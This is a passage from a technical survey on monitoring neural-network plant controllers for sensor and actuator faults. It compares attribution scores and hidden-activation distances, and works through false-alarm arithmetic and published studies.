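A monitor can calculate attributions after the controller has sent its command, so the calculation doesn't delay the valve. It only has to finish before the next sample. The table assumes a network with 52 inputs and one output, and 0.1 milliseconds for each forward or backward pass.

| Method | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
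| Gradient | 2 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 10 milliseconds |
| Shapley values, 200 random orders | about 10,400 | 1 second |
| Shapley values, exact | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 14,000 years |

Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 steps. Checking completeness shows whether the number is high enough. With 50 steps, the scores in the saturated example add up to −0.992 instead of −1, which is close enough for most purposes.

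Sampling random orders makes Shapley values practical to compute but adds noise, and halving the error takes four times as many orders. If the monitor draws new orders for every sample, the scores will fluctuate even when the plant is steady. Reusing the same orders removes the fluctuation but not the error. The one-second figure in the table assumes a single reference input. Averaging every calculation over 1,024 reference inputs would take about 18 minutes.

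When a controller has several actuators, the gradient methods need a backward pass for each actuator. Shapley values need no extra passes, because every forward pass produces all the commands.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) avoids the repeated calculation by training a second network to output the Shapley values directly. The paper proves that a sufficiently flexible network, trained to the best possible fit, gives exact values for every state that the policy visits. This guarantee suits the study of a healthy controller but is less useful for fault detection, because a fault can take the plant to states that the policy never visited in training. In the example plant, the two thermometers never differ by 2 until one of them fails.

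### Choosing the reference input

Integrated gradients and Shapley values explain the difference between the controller's command for the actual input and its command for a reference input, so changing the reference changes the scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate study that used two reference inputs to explain the same network's predictions of global mean temperature. The scores highlighted the tropics and subtropics when the reference was zero, and land and the midlatitude oceans when it was the average climate of 1850–1880.

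For a controller, one natural reference input is the setpoint with no disturbance, which is zero in the example. Another is the plant's typical state, which might be x = 0 with d = 2 if the feed is usually warm. A third is the recent average, say over the last hour.

The choice of reference can affect whether a fault is visible. In fault C, the controller has lost its weight on d, and the temperature settles at 0.8 when d = 2. The score of d measured from the setpoint is −0.8 when the controller is healthy and 0 under the fault. If the typical state is the reference instead, the score is 0 in both cases because d has not moved from its reference value. The lost weight then shows up only indirectly, in the temperature sensors' scores, which go from 0 to −0.48 and −0.16.

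When the recent average is the reference input, all the scores return to zero once the plant has been in its faulty state for longer than the averaging window. A slow drift may never produce a large score. The recent average is suitable for explaining a sudden change in the command, but a monitor that uses no other reference input will gradually treat a fault as normal.

The choice of reference input also matters when the actuator is at its limit. If the reference is the typical state, where the command is −0.8, the saturated command of −1 is only 0.2 lower. Integrated gradients attributes −0.15 of this change to y1 and −0.05 to y2. Shapley values attribute −0.1 to each, even though y1 has three times the weight of y2, because either sensor alone is enough to reach the limit.

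A reference input made by averaging may never occur in practice. If d is 0 on half of all days and 2 on the other half, its mean of 1 matches no actual day. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews the usual remedy, which is to calculate the scores from many real reference inputs and average the results, so that they depend less on any one reference. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out the drawback that the scores then explain the gap from an average output instead of the gap between two particular runs.

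Accuracy tests may not show which reference input to use. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared zero and the mean as reference inputs on two simulated physics problems and found no meaningful difference in how faithfully the scores reflected the model. It advises reporting the reference input with every attribution, since scores from different reference inputs may be uncorrelated. For a plant monitor, a sensible starting choice is a fixed healthy state from the reference period, one for each operating mode.

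Recording the two factors in the integrated gradients formula separately also helps. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits each score into the input's distance from the reference and the average slope along the path between them. In the saturated example, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, and the average slopes are −0.375, −0.125 and −0.25. In the unlimited linear controller, faults A and B change the distances but not the slopes, whereas fault C changes the slope for d from −0.4 to 0.

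### Sensors that move together

In a healthy plant, the sensor readings y1 and y2 always agree apart from noise. But calculating Shapley values requires computing the controller's command with one reading at its current value and the other "absent", and there are several ways to define absence.

Marginal Shapley values fill in the absent input from the reference data without regard to the other inputs. With x = 1 and d = 0, they give −0.6 to y1 and −0.2 to y2, matching the controller's weights. Conditional Shapley values fill in what the absent input would probably be, given the inputs that are present. If y1 reads 1, then y2 almost certainly reads 1 too, so either sensor alone accounts for the whole command of −0.8, and each gets −0.4. They would still get −0.4 each if the controller put all its weight on y1.

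Under fault A, where y1 reads 0.8 and y2 reads −1.2, the marginal values are −0.48 and +0.24. The conditional values are larger in magnitude, at −0.92 and +0.68, because their calculation still assumes that the sensors agree. Their size might make a fault easier to notice, but they no longer reflect how the controller weighs its inputs.

Sarpong and Commey summarize a long dispute over which definition to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour marginal values because conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that computing marginal values involves running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, where a network's output may be meaningless. This objection is serious for a nonlinear controller. But a monitor has to show which inputs the controller uses, and only marginal values guarantee a score of zero for an input it ignores. A broken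 sensor also produces some of these unusual combinations.

Conditional values are also harder to compute. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) note in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the conditional distributions are difficult to model with many inputs and take a lot of computation to estimate while a system is running. They calculate Shapley values during training and use them to give some inputs more influence on learning, which improved results on three simulated control tasks. But their scores explain the training algorithm's estimate of future reward, not the command. A warm feed, for example, could lower the expected reward even if it has no effect on the policy's command.

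Causal Shapley values use knowledge of which inputs physically affect which others. In the example plant, changing the reading of one thermometer has no immediate effect on the other, so the causal values would equal the marginal values. The two differ when one input affects another. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared them on a real robot arm. An earlier paper, *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (Remman and Lekkas, 2021), had questioned whether SHAP was accurate for a system with correlated inputs.

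The arm's learned controller had eight inputs, including three joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever. The joint angles largely determine those distances, so the two groups carry much of the same information. Remman and colleagues examined one moment each from when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Causal values generally gave more weight to the joint angles. Marginal values generally gave more to the distances, which made up over half of the total score for three of the four actions during the pull.

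They preferred the causal version because it seemed closer to human intuition, but it also had problems. During the grasp, it gave the lever's angle the lowest overall score, although the arm needs the lever's position. The software required them to specify that the joints affect the gripper, which is not necessarily true. The study shows that the ranking depends on the definition, but it can't show which ranking is right because there was no correct answer to compare with.

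Gradients can also pick out inputs that are only correlated with the ones that matter. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) trained a network to predict how a system responds to actions, then used gradients to identify the variables that the actions affect. About half of the selected variables were distractors that moved along with the affected ones. The network modeled a system rather than controlling one, but a controller trained on correlated sensors can rely on the wrong sensor in the same way. Its gradients will accurately show that reliance, but not that it makes no physical sense.

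### Controllers with memory

Many controllers use past readings as well as current ones. Integral action is a simple form of memory, and some neural networks carry an internal state from one step to the next. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) notes that such memory partly makes up for having few sensors, and describes attribution over both sensors and time lags.

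Attribution that ignores the controller's memory can leave a command unexplained. With integral action on y1 alone, under a bias of +2, y1 returns to 0, as described earlier, while the command settles at −0.4. Every current input is then at its setpoint, so attribution to current inputs gives zero, although the stored integral produces the entire command.

One solution is to treat each reading in a recent window as a separate input. Suppose a controller computes a running average h(next) = 0.75h + 0.25y and sends u = −0.8h(next). After a long period at y = 1, the command is −0.8, of which the latest reading contributes −0.2, the one before it −0.15, and so on. The last ten readings account for 94% of the command. The rest comes from the value of h at the start of the window, so that value also needs a score and a reference value. For an integrator, the stored value may account for nearly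 all of the command, because the effect of past readings doesn't decay.

Ten readings from each of 52 sensors make 520 inputs. Gradients still take little compute, but Shapley values need many more passes through the controller unless the engineer treats all ten readings from a sensor as one input. This grouping gives one score per sensor, so it doesn't show which of the ten readings influenced the action.

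### Validating a compressed-air controller

Bezold and colleagues applied these methods to a policy that controls industrial compressors. They modelled the compressed-air system of a tool factory, with one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors of 30 kW each and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The simulator was based on two weeks of measurements taken every five seconds. The policy's inputs are the system pressure, a short demand forecast and the current level of each compressor. Its training penalized energy cost, excess pressure and frequent switching. They trained four versions, with one or three compressors and forecasts of up to 25 seconds, and examined each in three steps.

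The first step, a perturbation test, held the pressure at fixed values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, the policy increased output as demand rose. Output rose smoothly with one compressor but in jumps with three, as the policy brought in more machines.

Pressure had the largest average absolute gradient over 800 random states in every version, followed by the first forecast value. Later forecasts and the compressor levels mattered little.

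Finally, they computed SHAP values for 120 states, using 1,024 random states as reference inputs. Pressure and the first forecast value again dominated, except in the version with three compressors and three forecast values. There, the level of compressor 1 scored higher than the first forecast value, although the order was reversed in the gradient results. Individual cases made physical sense, with low pressure and high expected demand pushing the output up, and high pressure and low demand pushing it down.

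They also applied SHAP to a policy after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only when the policy is reasonably competent. The odd ranking did correctly indicate a bad policy, but SHAP also gave compressor 1 a surprisingly high score for the same policy after full training, so an unexpected ranking does not prove a fault.

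The SHAP values explain the sum of all compressor commands, so an input that shifts work from one compressor to another could score close to zero. This may partly explain why the compressor levels seemed unimportant. The scores also cover only the current inputs, not the network's memory.

On one representative day of recorded factory demand, the simulated policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. It did so by keeping the average pressure lower while respecting the 8-bar limit. The study validated the policy before use, without drifting sensors or failing compressors, so it provides no evidence about fault detection.

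### Testing the scores against the controller's behaviour

Plausible scores can still be wrong. Jagtap proposes testing them by removing sensors. Control should get worse when a high-scoring sensor is removed, but not when a low-scoring one is. In the example plant, 50% of a deviation remains after each step when the sensors are healthy, 60% if y2 is stuck at its setpoint, and 80% if y1 is. These effects match the sensors' weights. The test has to run in a closed loop, preferably in simulation, because the controller's actions affect its future readings.

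Higgs and colleagues used a more exact standard. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations, and calculated the correct gradients and attributions from the equations. For all but one of the methods, the magnitudes of the network's scores correlated with the correct values of the same kind at 0.86 to 0.99. The correlation between gradients and attributions was only 0.19 to 0.33, so a gradient is a poor substitute for an attribution.

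The network's scores could be least accurate where its forecasts were best, because errors grow slowly in calm regions and a network can forecast well there even with the wrong slopes. A well-controlled plant may have the same problem, since it stays near its setpoint and the controller rarely has to respond to large deviations. An engineer should also check a controller's attributions in simulated upsets, where a wrong slope would visibly affect the plant, before recording them as healthy.

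## Turning attributions into an alarm

An attribution method can score every command the controller sends. To turn the scores into an alarm, the monitor needs a record of what they look like while the plant is healthy and a rule for deciding when they have changed too much.

The engineer first stores the vector of scores at every sample over a healthy reference period. In the example plant, with the setpoint and no disturbance as the reference input, this vector is

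a = (−0.6y1, −0.2y2, −0.4d)

The next step is to reduce each vector, or each window of recent vectors, to a number that grows when the scores look unusual. The engineer sets a threshold and decides how long the number must stay above it before the alarm sounds. Afterwards, the attribution method and the reference input must stay the same, because changing either would shift the scores even in a healthy plant.

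The reference period also has to include ordinary swings in load. When Bezold and colleagues varied the demand and the pressure in their compressed-air system, the SHAP values changed too. If the reference period covered only steady demand, the first normal swing could set off the alarm.

### Choosing a statistic

The simplest statistic is the average absolute attribution score of each input. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes a Google service that compares this average with its value during training. The average has the same units as the model's output, so for a controller that moves a valve, an engineer could set the alarm to sound when, for example, one sensor's average contribution changes by more than 5% of the valve's range.

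An alarm can also monitor each input's share of the total absolute score. With d = 0 and no noise, y1 accounts for 75% of the total in a healthy plant, however far the temperature strays, so ordinary upsets don't affect this statistic. Under fault A, where y1 reads 2 too high, the share falls only to 67%, because taking absolute values hides that the two scores now have opposite signs. Shares also become erratic when all the scores are close to zero.

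A third statistic measures the distance from the healthy mean:

D² = (a − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − m)

Here m is the mean of the scores in the reference period and S is their covariance matrix. D² is the T² statistic with every direction kept, applied to scores instead of readings. It accounts for scores that normally move together, but it can also cancel the weighting that attribution adds. In a linear controller whose weights are all nonzero, dividing by the usual spread of the scores cancels the weights, so D² is exactly the same whether the engineer computes it from the scores or from the raw readings. In a nonlinear network the cancellation is only partial, because the slopes change with the operating point.

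The engineer can leave the attribution scores in the units of the command and add up their squared deviations from the mean, so that an input with little influence on the command also has little influence on the alarm.

### False alarms per day

Suppose the monitor makes one independent check a second and each check has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the operator gets about 43 false alarms. With one check every three minutes, the same threshold gives one false alarm about every four days.

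Some studies count false alarms over a whole run instead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, defines the alarm time as the first moment the score exceeds the threshold. Its false positive rate is the chance that a successful run contains any alarm. If each hour of healthy operation counts as a run, the threshold above has a false positive rate of 83%.

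Monitoring more scores also causes more false alarms. At ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, attributing all 13 valve commands to all 930 sensors would produce 12,090 scores. If each score had its own threshold with a 0.05% false alarm rate, there would be about six false alarms at every check.

Requiring persistence reduces false alarms, but the required duration has to be longer than most healthy excursions, and all of it adds to the detection delay. If the checks were independent, three in a row would exceed the threshold by chance only about once in 250 years. In a real plant, a healthy excursion usually lasts for a while. If excursions last ten seconds, the 43 seconds above the threshold each day come in about four episodes, and a three-second rule removes hardly any of them.

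Verifying a low false alarm rate also takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.05%, one healthy sample in 2,000 exceeds the threshold. Measuring that rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 such samples, so about 200,000 independent healthy samples in total. Collecting them takes a little over two days at one sample a second, but almost 14 months at one every three minutes.

### Why the scores contain no new information

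When a controller's weights are frozen, its attribution scores depend only on its inputs. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the scores A(z) for inputs z fall in some region R. An engineer could instead find the set of all inputs z for which A(z) is in R, and sound the alarm whenever the current inputs are in that set. The two alarms would sound at the same moments, so they would have the same false alarms and the same delay.

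Every attribution monitor therefore has an equivalent that uses only the raw inputs, and the best possible test on the inputs is at least as good as the best test on the attribution scores. This also holds for tests on windows of data and for controllers with memory, provided that z includes the past readings or the stored state. It does not hold if a fault changes the controller's weights.

The scores can also contain less information than the inputs, as the zero gradients of a command at its limit do.

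Attribution can still be useful, because nobody knows the best possible test for a large plant. It weights each input by its effect on the command, and a simple test may work better on the weighted data.

### What the reweighting gains and costs

Suppose a plant has 50 independent inputs, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and one sensor shifts by 4. In healthy operation, T² is the sum of 50 squared readings, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The shift raises T² by 16 on average, which is only 1.6 standard deviations. The same shift moves that input's attribution by 4 standard deviations, provided the controller's action depends on the input.

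However, the shift is also 4 in the raw reading, so a fair comparison has to include separate limits on the readings and give every test the same overall false alarm rate. The table shows the approximate chance that a single sample raises an alarm after the shift when each test has an overall false alarm rate of 0.05%. The figures are for a controller that relies equally on 5 of the 50 inputs and ignores the rest.

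| Test | Faulty sensor is one the controller uses | Faulty sensor is one it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| T² on all 50 readings | 4% | 4% |
| Separate limits on all 50 readings | 34% | 34% |
| T² on the 5 nonzero scores | 40% | 0.05% |
| Separate limits on the 5 nonzero scores | 54% | 0.05% |

Most of the improvement over T² comes from testing the readings one at a time, which needs no attribution. Knowing which five inputs to watch raises the chance of an alarm from 34% to 54%. An engineer could get the same benefit by identifying the five inputs once and setting limits on those sensors. Attribution is more useful when the important inputs change with the operating point, because the scores update automatically.

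The last column shows the drawback of the attribution monitor. If a sensor fails and the controller ignores that sensor, the monitor raises no more alarms than it would in a healthy plant. The sensor may still matter to an operator or a safety interlock, and the controller may be wrong to ignore it. Taly and Sato give an example in which the right answer depends on two inputs but the model uses only one. A shift in the unused input ruins the model's accuracy, but that input's attribution stays at zero.

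### A biased sensor in the example plant

Suppose the healthy temperature varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores of y1 and y2 normally have the same sign, and y1's score is about three times y2's. Under fault A, they settle at −0.48 and +0.24.

The first score is 1.6 standard deviations from its healthy mean and the second is 2.4, so neither alone would cross a three-standard-deviation limit.

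An alarm triggered by opposite signs would catch the fault, but it would also go off on about 9% of healthy samples, because noise easily flips a sign when the temperature is close to its setpoint. The distance D² works much better because, for the two sensor scores, it averages 2 in healthy operation and reaches about 200 under the fault.

Almost all of that 200 comes from the difference between the sensors, which is 2.0, compared with a normal standard deviation of 0.14. The parity check, y1 − y2, detects the same discrepancy with one subtraction. Attribution adds only the size of each sensor's effect on the command, which may help an operator judge how urgent the fault is.

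### Explanation shift

An engineer can train a classifier to tell old attributions from new ones instead of choosing a statistic by hand. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute the attributions of a model's predictions for validation data and for a batch of new data, label the two sets 0 and 1, and train a second model to separate them.

The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random new sample a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier separates the two sets no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients show which inputs' attributions have changed. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labelled Truth Data*, dates the method to a 2022 workshop paper.

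The 2023 paper shows that monitoring attributions can give different results from monitoring inputs or predictions. In one example, a variable that the model doesn't use shifts by one standard deviation. A test on the raw inputs detects the change, but the attributions and predictions stay the same. In another, the model adds two inputs whose ranges swap. The range of the predictions stays the same, but the attributions for both inputs change. Similarly, a valve command in a plant could look normal while different sensors than usual were driving it.

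In a third example, the model predicts the product of two inputs, and only the correlation between them changes, from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 samples, tests on each input separately detect no change, but tests on the attributions show an overwhelming difference. This is consistent with the argument that attributions add no information, because a classical test on the two inputs together would also detect the change. With that many samples, their correlation coefficient would be about 45 standard errors from zero.

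The journal version, by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), compares the method with several alternatives. As the correlation between two inputs increased, the explanation shift measure tracked it with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.18 for a classifier on the raw inputs. The detector in this experiment was a logistic regression, which can't use a change in correlation that leaves the average of each input the same. The model multiplied the inputs together, so the change in correlation shifted its average attributions, which the logistic regression could detect.

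Explanation shift lost its advantage on US census data, where a growing share of the new data came from a group absent from the training data. Its correlation with the group's share was 0.98, compared with 0.99 for a standard statistical test on each raw input. These correlations measure how steadily an indicator rises as the data change, not how often it detects a change at a fixed false alarm rate.

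Mougan and colleagues argue, using conditional Shapley values, that a linear model's attributions reveal a change in the correlation between inputs. Taly and Sato give the linear model as a case where tests on one attribution at a time can miss such a change. Their conclusions differ because of the type of score. Taly and Sato's argument holds for marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients, where each score in a linear model depends only on its own input. A controller monitor needs scores of this type, so it has to test them jointly to find a fault like A.

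Explanation shift also can't detect a change in the correct output for the same inputs, which limits its use for actuator faults. Under fault B, for example, the weakened actuator needs a larger command for the same readings. With d = 2, the scores of y1 and y2 change from 0 to −0.40 and −0.13, but only because the temperature has already risen. With d = 0, the scores don't change.

The experiments used synthetic data, census records and a survey of software developers. None involved a plant controller or any other system whose outputs affect its next inputs.

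### E2D2, a complete drift alarm

In *E2D2*, Nugraha and Bauschert (2026) use attributions to build a full alarm for computer networks. They start with an intrusion detector, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records of harmless traffic. A large reconstruction error suggests an attack. Harmless traffic changes over time, which makes the detector less reliable, and E2D2 is meant to detect these changes. It attributes the reconstruction error to 20 features of the traffic, so it explains an anomaly detector's output rather than a control action.

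The monitor first scales each feature's scores by their usual spread in harmless traffic. It then takes windows of 500 samples, each starting 250 samples after the previous one, and finds the median score of every feature. The first five windows supply a reference median and a reference spread for each feature. For later windows, the shift in feature j is

zⱼ = (current median − reference median) / reference spread

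The spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median. A minimum value for the spread and a cap of 10 on the shift prevent extreme results. The monitor combines the shifts into a single drift score, either by taking the largest or by averaging the five largest. It raises an alarm when this score exceeds

θ = median + 2 × MAD

where both values come from the drift scores of the reference windows.

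Nugraha and Bauschert tested 48 versions on five sets of network traffic with four kinds of change, including a gradual doubling of five features and the sudden arrival of real attacks. The best version used integrated gradients and the largest shift. A filtered variant required three windows in a row to exceed 1.25 times the threshold. The table compares both with other methods. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of changed windows that raised an alarm, and F1 combines the two.

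| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per 100 unchanged windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2D2, best version | 0.725 | 0.950 | 0.802 | 45.3 |
| E2D2, filtered | 0.812 | 0.932 | 0.848 | 29.6 |
| Distance between SHAP values | 0.764 | 0.893 | 0.810 | 29.7 |
| PCA on raw inputs | 0.828 | 0.951 | 0.868 | 25.1 |

PCA on the raw inputs did better than filtered E2D2 on precision, recall and false alarms. E2D2 had an advantage, since Nugraha and Bauschert chose its best version and filter settings using results on the same test data.

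The false alarm rates are far too high for a plant. At one sample a second, there would be about 346 windows a day, and the filtered version would raise a false alarm on about 102 of them. The threshold is probably one reason. If the drift scores were Gaussian, a threshold two MADs above the median would give 9% false alarms. Five overlapping windows cover only 1,500 samples, too few to estimate the median or the MAD well. The same windows also set the reference medians, so their drift scores are likely to be too small. Using one healthy stretch for the reference values and a second for the threshold would avoid this last problem.

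The choice of attribution method changed the average F1 by only 0.02. Integrated gradients took about 30 seconds per test stream, compared with 0.3 seconds for plain gradients.

E2D2 also identifies the features behind each alarm. One or two features usually accounted for 88% to 93% of the total shift. For the gradual change, the overlap between the identified features and the five that had changed was 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.28 for such a short list. For changes in attack traffic, the overlap was only 0.12, out of a possible 0.32.

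Like the explanation shift experiments, these tests had no controller or feedback, so E2D2's result on network traffic can't show how often it would detect a drifting sensor in a plant.

### Alarms in production and in simulated driving

Attribution alarms have caught real faults in other systems. Taly and Sato describe a case from October 2019, when a Google engineer received an alert that an input to a recommendation model had suddenly lost importance. The model's accuracy had also dropped. A change to the company's infrastructure had left the input missing from many records. The engineer retrained the model, which then relied more on two other inputs. A count of missing values would have found the same fault, but the attribution also showed that the fault affected the predictions.

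Meta had less success with a continuous alarm. Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024), in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, studied advertising models with thousands of inputs. After another system detected a problem, they ranked the inputs by how much their attributions had changed. In 11 test cases, the top 30 inputs included 68% of the corrupted ones, compared with 35% for a ranking by correlation with the prediction. When they ran the same calculation continuously, many alarms were not caused by corrupted inputs, because changes in user behaviour and in the models also shifted the attributions. They compared each hour with the same hour on the previous day to reduce the effect of daily patterns.

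Attributions can also stay the same when something has gone wrong. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the inputs of models that classify tabular data and checked whether SHAP still ranked the same inputs highest. With one synthetic data set, the model's AUC fell from 94.7% to 84.6%, but the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest stayed in the same order. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones detected the added noise.

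Some of their other examples are weaker evidence against attribution. With household spending data, the ranking stayed almost the same, but so did the model's accuracy, so there was little for an attribution alarm to detect. Rankings are also a crude statistic, because every score can change greatly without changing the order. Zafar and colleagues focused on data that really had changed and left false alarms to further tests.

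The closest test to a learned controller comes from self-driving cars. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitored a driving network in a simulator using attention maps, which show the parts of the camera image that influence the network's output. It reduced each map to a single score and treated unusual scores as a warning. Bad weather, poor lighting and deliberate changes to the network caused the driving failures. ThirdEye predicted 98% of them, up to three seconds in advance, and did better than an existing failure predictor.

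*ThirdEye* explains the actions of a learned controller operating in a closed loop. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes two ways to compute its warning score: averaging the map's pixels, or measuring how badly a second network reconstructs the map. It also cautions that both scores are only proxies for the driving network's uncertainty. The 98% figure is little evidence of how well the method would work in a chemical plant, because fog and darkness change much of the camera image within seconds, whereas a drifting plant sensor may change one reading out of hundreds over several days.

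## Monitoring and testing the controller's internal components

Attribution to inputs treats the controller as a single function from measurements to commands. A neural network computes that function in layers of hidden units, and software can record each unit's output, called its activation. An engineer can monitor the activations while the controller runs the plant. The engineer can also run a copy of the controller on a separate computer, alter its activations and see how the command changes.

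The example controller becomes a small network if its hidden units form two groups:

f = 0.6y1 + 0.2y2 and g = 0.4d, with u = −(f + g)

The feedback group f produces the response to temperature, and the disturbance group g produces the response to the feed. A trained network would probably spread each response over many units, and the engineer would have to find them.

### Measuring how unusual the activations are

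One monitoring method was designed for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons in a video game. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its current form. The engineer runs the healthy policy, records the vector h of activations in the last hidden layer at every step, and groups the vectors by the action that the policy chose. Each action c then has its own mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new vector, the monitor computes the distance to every group and keeps the smallest:

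M(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is the D² statistic from the previous section, applied to activations, with a separate healthy mean for each action. If the activations for each action are Gaussian, the distance to the correct group follows a chi-squared distribution, so the engineer can set the threshold as for T².

Taking the minimum makes this threshold conservative, because the distance to the nearest group cannot exceed the distance to the correct one. Suppose h has a single entry with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for one action and 4 for the other. A threshold of three standard deviations should give 0.27% false alarms. But when the correct mean is 0, a value of 3.5 raises no alarm because it is 0.5 from the other mean. The false alarm rate falls to about half the intended value, but the monitor also becomes less sensitive to faults. For example,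 a fault that shifts the activation from 0 to 4 puts it in the middle of the other healthy group, where the monitor is least likely to detect it.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the method, tested it on random, adversarial and unfamiliar states in Atari games, and reported that it was effective. Those tests used screen images and a few discrete actions, which is very different from a plant with slowly drifting sensors. The 2024 version added tests on classical control problems and simulated driving, and a threshold that does not assume Gaussian activations.

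This threshold comes from conformal inference, which ranks the distances of healthy samples that the engineer held back from the fit. With 1,999 such samples, setting the threshold at the largest distance gives a false alarm rate of at most 0.05%. The threshold also accounts for the effect of taking a minimum, since the held-back distances are minimums too. But the guarantee requires new samples to be interchangeable with the held-back ones, and consecutive plant samples usually are not.

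### From discrete actions to valve positions

A valve command can take any value in a range, so there are no action classes to fit. The simplest replacement is one Gaussian for all healthy activations, but it fits poorly if the plant has several operating modes. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots in shops, instead measures the distance to the nearest component of a mixture. In a plant, the components could represent operating modes. Taking the minimum distance affects the threshold in the same way as before.

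*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) adapts the distance to robot models that turn camera images and an instruction into a sequence of movements. It fits a separate Gaussian to the last-layer activations at each position in the sequence. The monitor uses the largest of the distances, so one unusual position is enough to raise an alarm. Taking the maximum raises the false alarm rate, as separate thresholds on many scores do, whereas taking the minimum lowers it. *VLA-FAIL* therefore sets the threshold from calibration runs.

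In tests on six real manipulation tasks with two robot models, the distance's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.58 to 1.00. Adding a second detector, which checks whether successive movement plans agree, made performance more consistent across tasks. The complete monitor added 1 to 3 milliseconds to an action calculation that took 77 to 136 milliseconds. It can miss failures in which both the activations and the movements look ordinary, such as when a robot stops too early with no sign of uncertainty.

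Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, studied a simulated particle accelerator, which is closer to an industrial plant. A frozen reinforcement-learning controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets, and a monitor switches control to a slower method when the beam looks unfamiliar. They trained a separate network to compress each beam profile into three numbers and measured Mahalanobis distance in that three-dimensional space, so the monitor uses the plant's measurements rather than the controller's activations.

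As one magnet drifted along the beamline by up to a metre, the distance rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6. The study only plots this rise and doesn't report detection or false alarm rates. If the plotted values are squared distances, about one healthy profile in nine would exceed 6 under the Gaussian model the study assumes.

### What a hidden layer can lose

While the weights are frozen, activations depend only on the inputs, so like attribution scores they contain no new information about the plant, and they can contain much less than the inputs do. In the example controller, the feedback group adds the two thermometer readings. Under fault A, y1 reads 0.8 and y2 reads −1.2, a disagreement of 2, but f is only 0.24. If the healthy temperature varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the previous section, this value of f is 0.6 standard deviations from normal, so the hidden layer shows almost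 no sign of the disagreement.

Suppose also that d is 0 on half of all healthy days and 2 on the other half. The squared distance of (f, g) from its healthy mean is then about 1.4 under fault A, 2.8 under fault B and 3.6 under fault C. This squared distance averages 2 in healthy operation, and a chi-squared threshold for 0.05% false alarms is 15.2, so the monitor misses all three faults. A network that passed y1 and y2 through separate hidden units would preserve the disagreement, and the monitor would then easily detect fault A. Before relying on the monitor, the engineer can simulate sensor faults to find out which kind of network is in use.

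Fault C changes the weights, so here the activations do add information. With d = 2, g should be 0.8. If the controller has lost the weight from d to the hidden units, g is 0, as it would be on a normal day with d = 0. The monitor can detect the fault only if it records both d and g and checks that g = 0.4d. If the controller has instead lost the weight from g to the command, every hidden activation is correct for its inputs and only the command is wrong.

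For comparison, the engineer should also compute the same distance on the raw measurements. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, uses the distance this way, on states and transitions.

### Spectral changes between layers

Other monitors measure how activations change from one layer to the next. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, recorded activations at five depths in an image classifier, converted them to frequency spectra, and measured the difference between successive spectra. This difference averaged 6.99 for wrong classifications and 6.86 for correct ones. The two groups overlap so much that a random wrong classification would have a larger difference than a random correct one only about 54% of the time.

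Arunan then trained a second network to predict errors from the spectra, wavelet features and simple statistics of the activations. Its AUC averaged 79% over three training runs, but the individual runs scored 50%, 91% and 96%, so one did no better than chance. Removing the spectra from the 91% run raised its AUC to 96%, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. A Mahalanobis distance scored 33% in the same comparison, so wrong classifications tended to look more normal than correct ones.

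The study is hard to apply to a plant for two reasons. The second network learns from examples of failure, which a well-run plant seldom has. Also, the AUC fell to 52% in a preliminary test on a classifier with 18 layers instead of 50, and many plant controllers have only a few layers.

### Ablation and activation patching

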